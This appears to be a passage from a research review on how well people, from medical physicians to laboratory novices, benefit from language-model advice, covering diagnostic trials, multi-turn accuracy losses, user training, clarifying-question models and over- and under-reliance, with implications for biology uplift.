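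They also noticed that when physicians pasted in their own diagnoses along with the case, GPT-4's supposedly independent analysis seemed to follow theirs, although its instructions were to examine the case first. A novice who tells a model what they think went wrong might similarly steer it away from the right answer.

#### Physicians who only had to read the answer

The two most recent trials in the table are better evidence about recognition, because the physicians didn't have to ask the model anything. In Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, 53 participants, most of them kidney specialists, proposed diagnoses, saw suggestions that GPT-5 had already produced, and could then revise their own. In 178 cases, the participant was initially wrong and GPT-5 was right. Participants corrected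 their answer in 85 of these cases (48%) and didn't adopt the right diagnosis in the other 93, although it was on the screen.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, found a somewhat higher rate among 46 dermatology physicians. The physicians used CORA, which combines a language model with a search of medical literature and shows its sources. They started out wrong in 171 cases where CORA was right, and switched to the right answer in 110 of them (64%). The table's figure of 87.5% for CORA alone is calculated from the paper's counts, which imply that CORA was right in 644 of 736 decisions; the paper doesn't state the percentage.

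The physicians relied heavily on whether a source seemed to support CORA's answer. When at least one did, they adopted 77% of the right answers that contradicted their own, compared with 34% when none did. But they kept their own right answer in only 8 of 23 cases where a source seemed to support CORA's wrong one, compared with 23 of 25 where none did. Careful users should check sources, and doing so helped on balance here, but it didn't reliably separate right answers from wrong ones.

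These rates of 48% and 64% are close to the 50% estimated for the public in the Oxford trial, but the reasons may well differ. The physicians had already committed to another answer and had good grounds to trust their own judgement, while the public were choosing from a list of conditions they may never have heard of. Still, the physicians' results show that professional knowledge doesn't ensure that someone will accept a right answer.

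It also isn't clear that more experienced physicians gain more. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, 42 orthopaedic physicians diagnosed the same 40 cases before and after seeing suggestions from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Accuracy rose from 42% to 69% among physicians of intermediate rank and from 59% to 83% among senior physicians. The difference between the two groups' gains was not statistically significant. The study had no control group, so some of the improvement may come from looking at the cases twice.

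Medical students can gain a lot too. In the randomised trial *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, students chose the right main diagnosis 77.5% of the time with a model, compared with 32.4% without one. On one case, 85% of the students with a model were right and none of the controls were. Most of these students had studied medicine for about four years, so they weren't novices, but they were much less experienced than the physicians who gained almost nothing in 2023.

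The gap between the model alone and the model with a user therefore appears among physicians as well as novices. Its size varied widely among physicians, and the best results came when the user gave the model the complete case or when the scoring rewarded long answers. Most of the physicians gained something, while the members of the public in the Oxford trial gained nothing. This may reflect the physicians' training, but the two kinds of trial also differed in their tasks, models and control groups. Bentegeac and colleagues' controls had no other resources to consult, and Chanda and colleagues compared physicians' assisted answers with their unaided ones. The gains in these two trials would probably have been smaller against physicians who could search the internet.

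### What carries over to biology

The Oxford trial shows that people can fail to benefit from a model that nearly always knows the answer. It can't show that this happened in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, because nobody knows how often the models there could have solved the participants' problems. K was about 0.95 in the Oxford trial, but it may have been much lower in cloning, where the models often gave wrong DNA sequences.

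Leaving out important facts is likely to be at least as serious a problem in the laboratory, because participants in the Oxford trial omitted symptoms they had just read in a written description, and a laboratory novice has no such description.

The marking in the Oxford trial was also more forgiving than laboratory work. A participant who named three conditions got full credit if one was on the doctors' list, whereas one wrong material can ruin a cloning experiment. Choosing well among a model's suggestions therefore matters more in the laboratory, and the Oxford participants were barely better than chance at it.

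Laboratory novices, however, have far more time and more reason to read the answers carefully. The Oxford participants received £2.25 for one attempt at a short task, while Hong and colleagues' participants could keep trying for eight weeks.

Novices in a laboratory can also get evidence that an answer was wrong, which the Oxford participants never had. If the cells die, the novice can tell the model so and ask what to change. This should help most when an attempt is quick and the cause of failure is easy to see. In a long procedure such as cloning, a failed result may not show which piece of advice was wrong, so the novice can easily change the wrong thing on the next attempt.

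## Experiments on prompting skill, training and interface

In the Oxford trial, users often left out symptoms, and the models then missed conditions they could have identified. If poor prompts cause such failures, it might help to teach people to write better ones, or to build systems that depend less on how people prompt them. Researchers have tried both, mostly outside biology.

In an early study of untrained users, *Why Johnny Can't Prompt*, Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues (2023) watched ten people without expertise in AI try to improve a chatbot that talked a cook through a recipe. The participants used the team's own tool, BotDesigner, which lets people build chatbots from GPT-3 using only natural-language instructions, according to Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*. GPT-3 was much weaker than today's models.

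Novice prompters tended to judge an instruction to a chatbot by a single trial. If the chatbot did what they wanted once, they moved on, and if it failed once, they often concluded that it couldn't do the task. They also wrote to it as they would to a person, and preferred to explain what they wanted rather than give examples, although examples often worked better with GPT-3.

Today's models follow plain instructions much better, so some of these habits matter less now. Designing a chatbot is also a different task from asking why an experiment failed. But judging a model by one attempt is still a mistake, because a model can do well or badly on the same problem, especially in a long conversation.

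### Why asking in pieces gets worse answers

A novice at the bench may tell a model that some cells are dying and mention only after reading the reply that the liquid has turned cloudy. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested how giving information in stages like this affects a model's answers. They split 600 complete instructions from existing benchmarks into pieces. One was a school maths problem about how long a boy needs to make 60 snowballs when some keep melting. The first piece gave only the general question, and each later piece added one fact, such as how many snowballs he makes in an hour. GPT-4o-mini played the user and revealed at most one piece per message.

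They tested 15 models, including o3, which participants in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial could also use. The tasks were writing code, database queries and commands for other software, solving maths problems, describing tables and summarising documents. They ran each instruction ten times, producing more than 200,000 conversations in total.

Every model did worse on every task when the instruction came in pieces, and scores fell by an average of 39% of their original value. The loss in points varied a lot, with GPT-4.1 falling from 93% to 46% on database queries and from 92% to 71% on maths. The reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, did no better than the others, and o3 lost 36% of its original score.

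Models that received all the pieces as a list in one message kept 95% of their original score, so the rewording didn't cause the drop. The scoring was also lenient, since a conversation ended as soon as the model gave a correct answer, while a model that answered too early and got it wrong could usually try again.

Laban and Hayashi also compared good and bad runs of the same instruction. A model's score in its best tenth of runs fell by only 16%, but the gap between its best and worst runs more than doubled, to about 50 points. So the models could often still solve the problem, but whether they did in a given run depended heavily on luck.

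The models tended to propose a full solution before they had all the facts, fill the gaps with assumptions, and keep relying on those assumptions after the user supplied the real facts. In a smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, splitting an instruction across two messages hurt performance about as much as splitting it across eight.

The table shows how far repeating the facts helped these two models on the four tasks with right or wrong answers.

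| How the model received the facts | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction in one message | 86.8% | 93.0% |
| All the pieces listed in one message | 84.4% | 90.9% |
| One piece per message | 50.4% | 59.1% |
| One piece per message, repeating the earlier ones each time | 61.8% | 65.3% |
| One piece per message, then all of them again at the end | 66.5% | 76.6% |

Repeating everything at the end recovered about half of GPT-4o's loss, but its score was still 14 points lower than when it received the same list at the start of a new conversation. The earlier exchange must have hurt its performance. Laban and Hayashi therefore advise users whose conversation has gone wrong to put the facts into one message and start a new conversation.

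The problem doesn't affect every task. The two models' scores hardly changed when they translated a document a few sentences at a time, because each new sentence left the earlier translations intact. Scores should fall most on tasks where one new fact can change the whole answer. This might partly explain why participants in the laboratory trial got worse help with cloning than with cell culture, since the right materials for cloning depend on the whole design. Nobody has tested this explanation, and the models may have known less about cloning.

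Laban and Hayashi think their figures understate the losses in real use, because their simulated user always supplied every fact in the end and never got frustrated or misunderstood anything. Real users also add facts late, as some did in the Oxford trial. Even a novice who eventually tells the model everything may therefore get a worse answer than an expert who gives the same facts at once.

### Newer models still lose accuracy

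*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, September 2026) repeated the experiment with five models and found smaller losses. On a scale from 0 to 100, splitting the instructions lowered scores by 14 points for GPT-5.6 Luna, 16 for Grok 4.5, 19 for GPT-4o, 21 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 22 for Qwen3-14B.

Some of the improvement must come from the way the researchers ran the test rather than from newer models, because GPT-4o took part in both experiments and its average loss over the six tasks fell from about 28 points to about 19. Comparing models within the new experiment is fairer, and there GPT-5.6 Luna lost about 30% less than GPT-4o. Grok 4.5 had the highest score on complete instructions but lost more than GPT-5.6 Luna, so a high benchmark score doesn't guarantee that a model will do well when a question arrives in pieces.

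Li and colleagues also tested whether the models' own replies caused failures. They kept the user's messages, replaced every earlier model reply with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, this turned 303 of 595 failures (51%) into successes, but also 195 of 1,329 successes (15%) into failures. Some of these answers would have changed anyway, since a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Still, in many of the failed conversations the user had evidently given the model enough information, and better wording may not have been necessary.

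*Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found that letting the model search a collection of documents improved its answers, but every search method tested still did worse when the question came in pieces. This is partly because searching with a fragment of a question finds different documents from searching with the whole question.

Results from other kinds of conversation are mixed. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses real patients' questions, GPT-5 scored 75 out of 100 on opening questions and 59 on the next ones. The follow-up questions may have been harder, so this doesn't show that the conversation caused the drop. In *MIRAGE* (2026), a test of how well personal assistants use earlier evidence, GPT-5's accuracy stayed almost the same when the surrounding conversation changed, while most of the open models became much less accurate. Such losses are therefore still common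 in 2026, but they depend on the model and the task.

### Does training users help?

The most encouraging result on training comes from a trial with physicians in Pakistan, though it didn't test training directly. LUMS, the Lahore university whose researchers ran the trial, reports that 58 physicians completed 20 hours of instruction in using AI, including how to recognise wrong answers. Physicians with GPT-4o then scored 71% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 43% for those with conventional online resources. The abstract of *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* gives the number of participants as 60 and the trial dates as December 2024 to May 2025.

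Because both groups took the course, the 28-point difference measures the effect of giving trained physicians a model. It doesn't show how much untrained physicians would have gained. It can be used as evidence about training only by comparing it with results from other trials.

American physicians who had no such course obtained only about 11% of the available gain in the diagnostic trial by Goh and colleagues. The LUMS account doesn't give a score for GPT-4o alone, but no model can score above 100%, so if GPT-4o alone beat the controls, the realised share was at least

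(71 − 43) / (100 − 43) = 0.49

The trained physicians therefore obtained at least half of what the model could have added. Training may be the reason, but the Pakistani trial also used a newer model and took place in a different country. Its control group also scored much lower (43% compared with 74%), which suggests that the cases, the marking or the physicians' usual resources differed.

This kind of task may not require a long course. The physicians in the trial by Everett and colleagues did well after a short demonstration of how to paste in the whole case, though they also had a customised model. Pasting in the whole case also puts all the facts into one message, which avoids the losses that Laban and Hayashi measured.

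The participants in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial had four hours of training, while LUMS reports 20 hours for the physicians in the Pakistani trial. *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support* (Akhtar, 2025), the Pakistani trial's registration, required at least ten hours of training in using GPT-4o, writing prompts and evaluating the output. On either figure the physicians had considerably more instruction than Hong's participants, for whom four hours may have been too little.

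But the novices then had up to 156 hours of laboratory sessions to practise. Unlike the physicians, they had no written case to paste in. Sixteen more hours of training on prompts might teach people to give more detail without teaching them which details matter. RAND's language-model specialists scored high, but the researchers attributed this mainly to careful reading of the literature, so it doesn't show whether such training would help.

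If researchers assigned training and access to a model separately at random, they would have four groups, and the extra benefit that training brings to model users would be

(trained with model − trained without) − (untrained with model − untrained without)

Comparison groups without a model matter because a good course may also improve people's reasoning or their web searches. If the aim is only to find out whether training helps people who have a model, two groups are enough, but they would have to be large. In the laboratory trial, 16% of the 77 participants with models succeeded at cloning. A new trial would need about 110 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a course that doubled this rate to 32%.

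### Systems that take over some of the asking

A specialist can write the instructions once instead of teaching every user to prompt. Gregory Kestin, a physics lecturer at Harvard, and his colleagues did this for an AI tutor based on ChatGPT. KQED's *An AI Tutor Helped Harvard Students Learn More Physics in Less Time* describes their instructions, which were to keep replies short, reveal only one step at a time, and encourage students to try a problem before seeing the answer. They also gave the tutor the correct solutions so that it wouldn't make up its own.

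Fewer than 200 students took part in the experiment in the autumn of 2023. Half learned a topic with the tutor at home while the rest attended their usual class, and the following week the groups swapped. Students learned more than twice as much with the tutor, as measured by brief tests before and after each lesson, and they took less time. Kestin and his colleagues published the results in *Scientific Reports* in 2025, as the Center for Engaged Learning records.

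A student using this tutor didn't need to know how to prompt it, because the teachers had already chosen the problems and the teaching method. But the study compared the tutor with a class rather than with ordinary ChatGPT, so it can't show how much the teachers' instructions helped. Giving the tutor the solutions also removed most of the risk of wrong answers, which nobody could do for a novice whose experiment has failed for an unknown reason. Kestin thinks the tutor works better for introducing new material than for problems that require knowing a lot about the student.

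Experiments in Denmark did compare a purpose-built system, ChatTutor, with ordinary ChatGPT. The University of Copenhagen (2025) reports that students learned more with ChatTutor than with either ChatGPT or no AI, and that the researchers got the same result when they repeated the experiment with 234 high school students. This is better evidence that design can make up for questions users don't ask. But these experiments, like Harvard's, measured what students learned, and a novice in a laboratory could complete a task with a model's help without learning much.

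#### Training models to ask questions

A system can also ask the user for the missing facts. Ordinary training tends to discourage this, because it rewards a model for the quality of its next reply, and a full answer usually looks more helpful than a question. In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) instead rewarded each reply for how well the conversation turned out, which they estimated by simulating the next few messages with another model playing the user. A question that led to a better answer later could then score higher than an immediate guess.

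They trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, in this way. They report an average improvement in task performance of 18.5%, also a relative figure, over the best untrained version, which was the same model instructed to ask questions. The trained version behind this figure solved 16.5% of hard maths problems, up from 12.5%, and 13% of coding problems, up from 11%. Its scores stayed low because asking better questions couldn't supply the ability that the small model lacked.

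On a separate test with ambiguous questions, GPT-4o asked for clarification 15% of the time and the trained model 53%. But the trained model also asked when it didn't need to. It answered 72% of the clear questions directly, compared with 96% for GPT-4o.

A rough calculation shows why this matters for novices. Suppose a user mentions an important detail unprompted with probability m. If not, the model asks about it with probability q, and the user then answers correctly with probability r:

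chance that the model learns the detail = m + (1 − m) × q × r

In the 30 Oxford conversations that Bean and colleagues read, 14 first messages were complete, so m might be about 0.47. If r is 0.9, a model that asks 15% of the time gets the detail in 54% of cases, and one that asks 53% of the time gets it in 72%. These numbers come from different settings, and a model may ask about the wrong thing, so the result is only an illustration. It suggests that asking questions could make up for a good part of what users leave out, provided they can answer. A novice in a laboratory can say whether a liquid is cloudy, but may not be able to say whether cells look healthy.

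When a user gives a detail late in a conversation, the model may already be relying on a guess. *Found in Conversation* (2026) describes a way to train models to wait until they have the facts, then answer as they would have if given the complete instruction at once. This training raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on instructions split across messages from 45% to 72%. Much of the loss from splitting instructions can therefore be avoided without any change in the user, at least for a small model on tasks similar to those it was trained on.

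There is less evidence from real users. Wu and colleagues had 201 people write a blog post, story or personal statement with one of three assistants. Those with the trained model were 17.6% more satisfied than those with the original and took 10.4% less time. The model that was only instructed to ask questions often repeated itself, and people took longer with it than with the original. The writers rated the quality of their own documents, which is reasonable for a personal statement but would be a poor test in biology, where a novice might be just as satisfied with a plan that can't work.

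### Do agents make the user's skill matter less?

By 2026 many people were using models as agents, which plan a task, search for information, run software and check the results without waiting for a prompt at each step. Users may need less skill with agents, because an agent can turn a vague request into precise questions and can read a file instead of relying on someone's description of it.

Measurements so far cover only parts of this. Laban and Hayashi tested repeating the facts, which is one simple thing an agent might do, and this recovered between a fifth and a half of GPT-4o's loss. *MIRAGE* is more encouraging because GPT-5 stayed accurate while using search tools, though the test was about remembering evidence, not working out what a user had failed to mention. Li and colleagues say it is not yet known whether their findings hold for longer tasks done by agents.

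None of these experiments compared skilled and unskilled users. To find out whether agents make skill less important, researchers would need to randomly assign both kinds of user to a chatbot or an agent, and see whether the gap between skilled and unskilled users is smaller with the agent. A higher average score with agents wouldn't show this, because experts might gain as much as novices or more. In Anthropic's exercises with Claude Mythos 5.1 in 2026, scientifically trained users still reported that they needed their own knowledge to get useful answers.

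In the laboratory, agents should help most where the relevant facts are already on a computer. For a cloning task, an agent could open the DNA sequences, compare them with the inventory and test its design with specialised software, so the novice would have less need to know what to ask. In cell culture, the agent would still depend on the novice to notice and report changes in the dish. If a trial with agents found large gains in cloning and small ones in cell culture, the reverse of the 2025 pattern, that would suggest that agents had removed much of the difficulty of knowing what to ask. It could also mean that the newer models knew more about cloning.

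## Studies of trust: when users accept wrong answers and reject right ones

Even if a system does most of the asking, the user still has to decide whether to believe the answer. A trained biologist can compare it with what they know. A novice usually can't, and has to rely on signs that require no knowledge of biology, such as how fluent, long or confident the answer is, or whether a second model agrees.

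These signs are not very reliable. Models can be fluent when they are wrong, and *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) reports that instant, fluent answers remove the feeling of difficulty that normally prompts people to check, especially novices. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that fluent, assured language makes people defer more, but says none of the studies it covers tested this directly. Moore (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that models' stated confidence is too high on average, more so on hard tasks, and too low on the easiest ones. A novice who relies on it is therefore most likely to be misled on hard questions.

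### Two separate errors

A model's answer can be right or wrong, and the user can accept or reject it, which gives four outcomes:

| | User accepts the answer | User rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is right | Good decision | Under-reliance |
| Answer is wrong | Over-reliance | Good decision |

As in the fuller model of copying, we need two numbers to describe a user, the share of right answers they accept and the share of wrong answers they accept. The difference between them measures how well the user recognises good answers. A general warning that the language model makes mistakes will tend to lower both numbers, but it won't help users tell right answers from wrong ones because it doesn't identify the mistakes.

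Suppose a novice accepts 90% of a model's right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. After a stern warning, they accept 60% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones. When they reject an answer, they work out their own, which is right 10% of the time. The table shows the results for 100 questions, with a model that is right 50% of the time and one that is right 90% of the time. All the figures are invented.

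| | 50% model, no warning | 50% model, warning | 90% model, no warning | 90% model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 45 | 30 | 81 | 54 |
| Right answers rejected | 5 | 20 | 9 | 36 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 40 | 25 | 8 | 5 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 10 | 25 | 2 | 5 |
| Expected score | 46.5 | 34.5 | 82.1 | 58.1 |

With the weaker model, the warning leads the novice to accept 15 fewer wrong answers and reject 15 more right ones. With the better model, the novice accepts only 3 fewer wrong answers and rejects 27 more right ones, so the same warning does more harm as models improve.

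A test score treats a wrong answer as no worse than a blank, but a wrong answer in a laboratory can waste weeks of work. If a warning lowers both acceptance rates equally, and we ignore the few questions novices get right by themselves, it pays only when

harm from a wrong answer / benefit from a right one > m / (1 − m)

where m is the model's chance of being right. For the 50% model, a wrong answer has to do more harm than a right one does good. For the 90% model, it has to do more than nine times as much.

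In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), 400 people answered logic questions from the American law school admission test (LSAT) or estimated quantities from images, then saw a model's advice and answered again. The advice came with a disclaimer, with highlighting of the words the model was unsure about, or in a form that only implied the answer. These changes reduced over-reliance but generally didn't make people better at relying on the model only when it was right. In some conditions, people became more confident after making the wrong decision about whether to rely on it. Neither task needs specialist knowledge, so the participants weren't quite in the position of a novice reading about virology.

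### How well people can judge an answer they don't understand

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to that position. The researchers recruited 301 Americans online, most without expertise in the subjects. Each participant saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. Some saw multiple-choice questions from school to professional level, answered by GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2, and others saw trivia questions answered by a version of GPT-4o. The researchers chose questions on which the models' confidence varied widely, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time.

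A model assigns a probability to each possible answer. Users normally don't see these probabilities. Steyvers and colleagues compared how well the probabilities and the participants' estimates distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Their measure, the AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models' probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78. People reading the explanations scored 0.59 or 0.60, only slightly better than guessing. They also overestimated how often the models were right.

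In a second experiment, the researchers varied how long the explanations were and how certain they sounded. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. The briefest replies gave only the answer and a statement of confidence. People trusted longer explanations more, but these didn't make them any better at telling right answers from wrong ones (the AUC was 0.54 for the longest and 0.57 for the briefest). This is a bad sign for novices in biology, because models often answer practical questions at length.

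People responded sensibly to phrases such as "I am not sure". Steyvers and colleagues therefore looked only at the cases where the wording happened to match the model's hidden probability. There, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but their own answers didn't improve because they knew no better answer to give. On a test, recognising a mistake does little to help someone who can't correct it. It should help more in a laboratory, where a doubtful novice can ask again or search elsewhere before using up materials.

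On the multiple-choice questions, the two models were right about 49.5% of the time on average, and participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When participants chose a different answer, the model was right 39% of the time and they were right 33% of the time. Of every 100 model answers, participants therefore accepted about 42 or 43 right ones and 39 or 40 wrong ones, and rejected about 7 right ones and 11 wrong ones. By this estimate, they accepted about 86% of the right answers and 78% of the wrong ones.

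By overruling the model, participants in Steyvers and colleagues' study corrected about six answers in a hundred and replaced about seven right answers with wrong ones. Under-reliance therefore barely lowered their overall accuracy, and they scored within about two points of the models. In the Oxford medical trial, by contrast, people used only about half of the right answers that came up in their conversations. One likely reason for the difference is that Steyvers and colleagues' participants saw a single clear answer, while the Oxford participants had to pick one out of a conversation that often mentioned several conditions.

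### Making people think before they accept

If people accept wrong answers because they don't stop to think, making them stop might help. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied this idea to AI advice. They took it from medicine, where doctors use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to interrupt hasty judgements. They had 199 members of the public look at photographs of meals, pick out the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and choose a replacement, with advice from a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time.

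Some people saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to decide for themselves first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion. These three designs are what the researchers call cognitive forcing functions. On the questions the AI got wrong, people picked the right ingredient this often:

| | Right ingredient | Followed the AI's wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
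| No AI | 49% | – |
| Suggestion shown immediately | 8% | 64% |
| Forced reflection | 27% | 48% |

Forced reflection clearly reduced over-reliance, but when the AI was wrong, people still did much worse than those who had no AI. Overall scores were almost the same with forced reflection (57%) and without it (56%), so people must have lost about as much on the AI's right suggestions as they gained on its wrong ones. Since a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, the overall scores imply that when the suggestion was right, people picked the right ingredient about 72% of the time if they saw it immediately and about 67% of the time with forced reflection.

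Forced reflection was still more selective than a general warning would be, because it lowered acceptance of wrong suggestions by 16 percentage points and of right ones by only about 5. If these rates stayed the same, forced reflection would raise the score from about 40% to 47% with an AI that is right half the time, but lower it from about 66% to 63% with one that is right 90% of the time.

People also disliked the designs that worked best, and people who enjoy hard thinking benefited more. Researchers studying AI-assisted writing have since taken up the idea. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much interruption can lower performance. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) points out that most earlier studies used multiple-choice decisions; a novice at the bench rarely has a list of options. In the trial by Everett and colleagues,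 physicians did no better when they formed their own opinion before seeing the model's.

### Does subject knowledge protect people from wrong advice?

Several experiments have deliberately given medical professionals wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025, in which 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases. All had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. They could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

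Physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9%, and those given recommendations with planted errors in half of the cases scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 points (95% CI 8.3 to 19.7). If the cases without errors were unaffected, the loss on the cases with errors was about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, so the loss among those who did may have been nearer 40 points.

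Everyone took the course, so the trial can't show how much the course protected them. The trial also had no group without a model, so some of the 14 points may reflect the loss of good advice rather than harm from bad advice. However, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong AI advice lowered accuracy well below what they achieved unaided. The review adds that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong advice more often, and that people defer more when an answer is hard to check.

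*Augmentation or erosion?* summarises a study by Dratsch and colleagues that gives the clearest comparison of users by experience. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. The very experienced group was therefore more than twice as likely to resist a wrong suggestion, but still misrated more than half of the mammograms that came with one. The system wasn't a language model, and the radiologists couldn't ask it questions.

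The next table compares acceptance rates for people with and without subject knowledge. The last row comes from the dermatology trial by Chanda and colleagues, in which physicians changed their own right answer to a wrong one in 17 of 48 cases.

| Participants | Accepted right advice | Accepted wrong advice | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public, mixed subjects (Steyvers and colleagues) | 86% | 78% | 8 |
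| Public, nutrition, suggestion shown immediately (Buçinca and colleagues) | 72% | 64% | 8 |
| Public, nutrition, forced reflection (Buçinca and colleagues) | 67% | 48% | 19 |
| Dermatology physicians (Chanda and colleagues) | 64% | 35% | 29 |

The physicians were more selective, as the explanation predicts for people who know the subject. But the rows aren't strictly comparable, because the physicians' figures cover only cases where their first answer differed from the model's and one of the two was right, while the public's figures count every agreement. The physicians could also see the model's sources. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) cites a large experiment in which explanations alone made people accept more answers, both right and wrong, while citing sources was associated with less over-reliance.

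#### Agreement between models

A novice can also check whether several models agree, and this check has some experimental support. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial in which 72 physicians saw recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, half of which contained planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each case, based on the average rating from three language models of different families. Unlike a general warning, the traffic light indicated which answers to doubt. The group that saw both scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

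But planted errors may make this look easier than it is. The researchers inserted mistakes that ChatGPT hadn't made, so other models had a good chance of spotting them. When a model makes its own mistake, others may make the same one. Suppose two models are each right 60% of the time. If their errors are independent and their wrong answers match a quarter of the time, they agree on the right answer for 36% of questions and on a wrong one for 4%, so an answer they agree on is right 90% of the time. If they are both right on 40% of questions and give the same wrong answer on 20%, an agreed answer is right only 67% of the time. Nobody has reported how often the models in Hong and colleagues' trial made the same mistakes in molecular cloning, where they often went wrong.

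### When a person and an AI do better together than apart

A person who could tell which of an AI's answers were right should be able to outperform it by accepting those and correcting the rest. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people with an AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64, a difference measured in standard deviations), but worse than either people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

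The result depended heavily on which of the two was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the pair beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). One experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe shows both patterns, with the same interface and the same AI accuracy:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
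| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Choosing between the two at random could never give 90% on the birds, so people must have been partly able to tell when the AI was wrong. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. Biology novices are like the people judging hotel reviews, since the models score far above them on written questions. On this evidence, a model should help them a good deal on such questions but leave them below its own score, as Zhang and colleagues found on most of their tests.

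Luck sometimes inflates the score of whichever does better alone, the person or the AI, just as it can inflate the score of the best of several models. This makes pairs look worse by comparison, but it can't explain why they beat both when the person was better than the AI. The experiments also involved doctors, students and online workers, and mostly used older kinds of AI.

In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an update limited to generative AI, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone used AI agents to search for and analyse 420 papers. People with an AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.35). Only 171 of the 1,955 results included a score for the AI alone, and the researchers checked just 30 papers by hand at each stage. Online workers gained less than other participants, so results from the public may not apply to motivated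 novices in a laboratory.

### People overestimate how well they do with a model

A novice who thinks the work is going well has little reason to ask the model another question. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) had 246 Americans answer 20 LSAT logic questions with access to ChatGPT-4o and a button for copying each question. On average, participants got 13.0 right but thought they had got 16.5. ChatGPT alone averaged 13.65, and people working without AI in an earlier study averaged 9.45, so the realised share was (13.0 − 9.45) / (13.65 − 9.45) = 0.85.

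These people used most of what the model could offer but overestimated how much that was. They thought ChatGPT alone would have got 17.7 questions right, about four too many, which probably explains much of their overconfidence in themselves. Their confidence was only slightly higher for right answers, averaging 82 out of 100, than for wrong ones, at 77, with an AUC of 0.62. That is close to what Steyvers and colleagues found, although logic questions require no specialist knowledge. The pattern was the same in a second study of 452 people, who were offered payments for accurate self-assessment.

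Participants who said they understood AI technology well overestimated their scores slightly more (a correlation of 0.21) and were no better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. This suggests that a course on how models work wouldn't by itself teach people when to doubt them. Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* adds that stopping after one prompt limits ChatGPT's usefulness more than users realise.

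The LSAT participants never found out which of their answers were wrong. In Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, where cells died and cloning failed, participants became less convinced over the weeks that the models helped. Failed experiments may correct a novice's overconfidence in a model, but they can also lead the novice to distrust its good advice as well as its bad advice.

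## Other explanations: hand skill, model errors and question format

A novice may ask a model good questions, follow its correct answers and still fail, because laboratory work can depend on skills that people don't learn from text. The model may also be wrong, or benchmarks may have overstated its knowledge of practical work. Any of these could produce a result as weak as the one in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, even if the participants were good at getting information from the models.

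### Skills that text doesn't teach

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, argued in her 2014 book *Barriers to Bioweapons* that the need for tacit knowledge is the main obstacle to making biological weapons. As George Mason University (2024) summarises her view, even someone who thoroughly understands the civilian uses of biological agents can't easily make a weapon. New tools, including AI, don't remove the obstacle, because they create problems that require new expertise.

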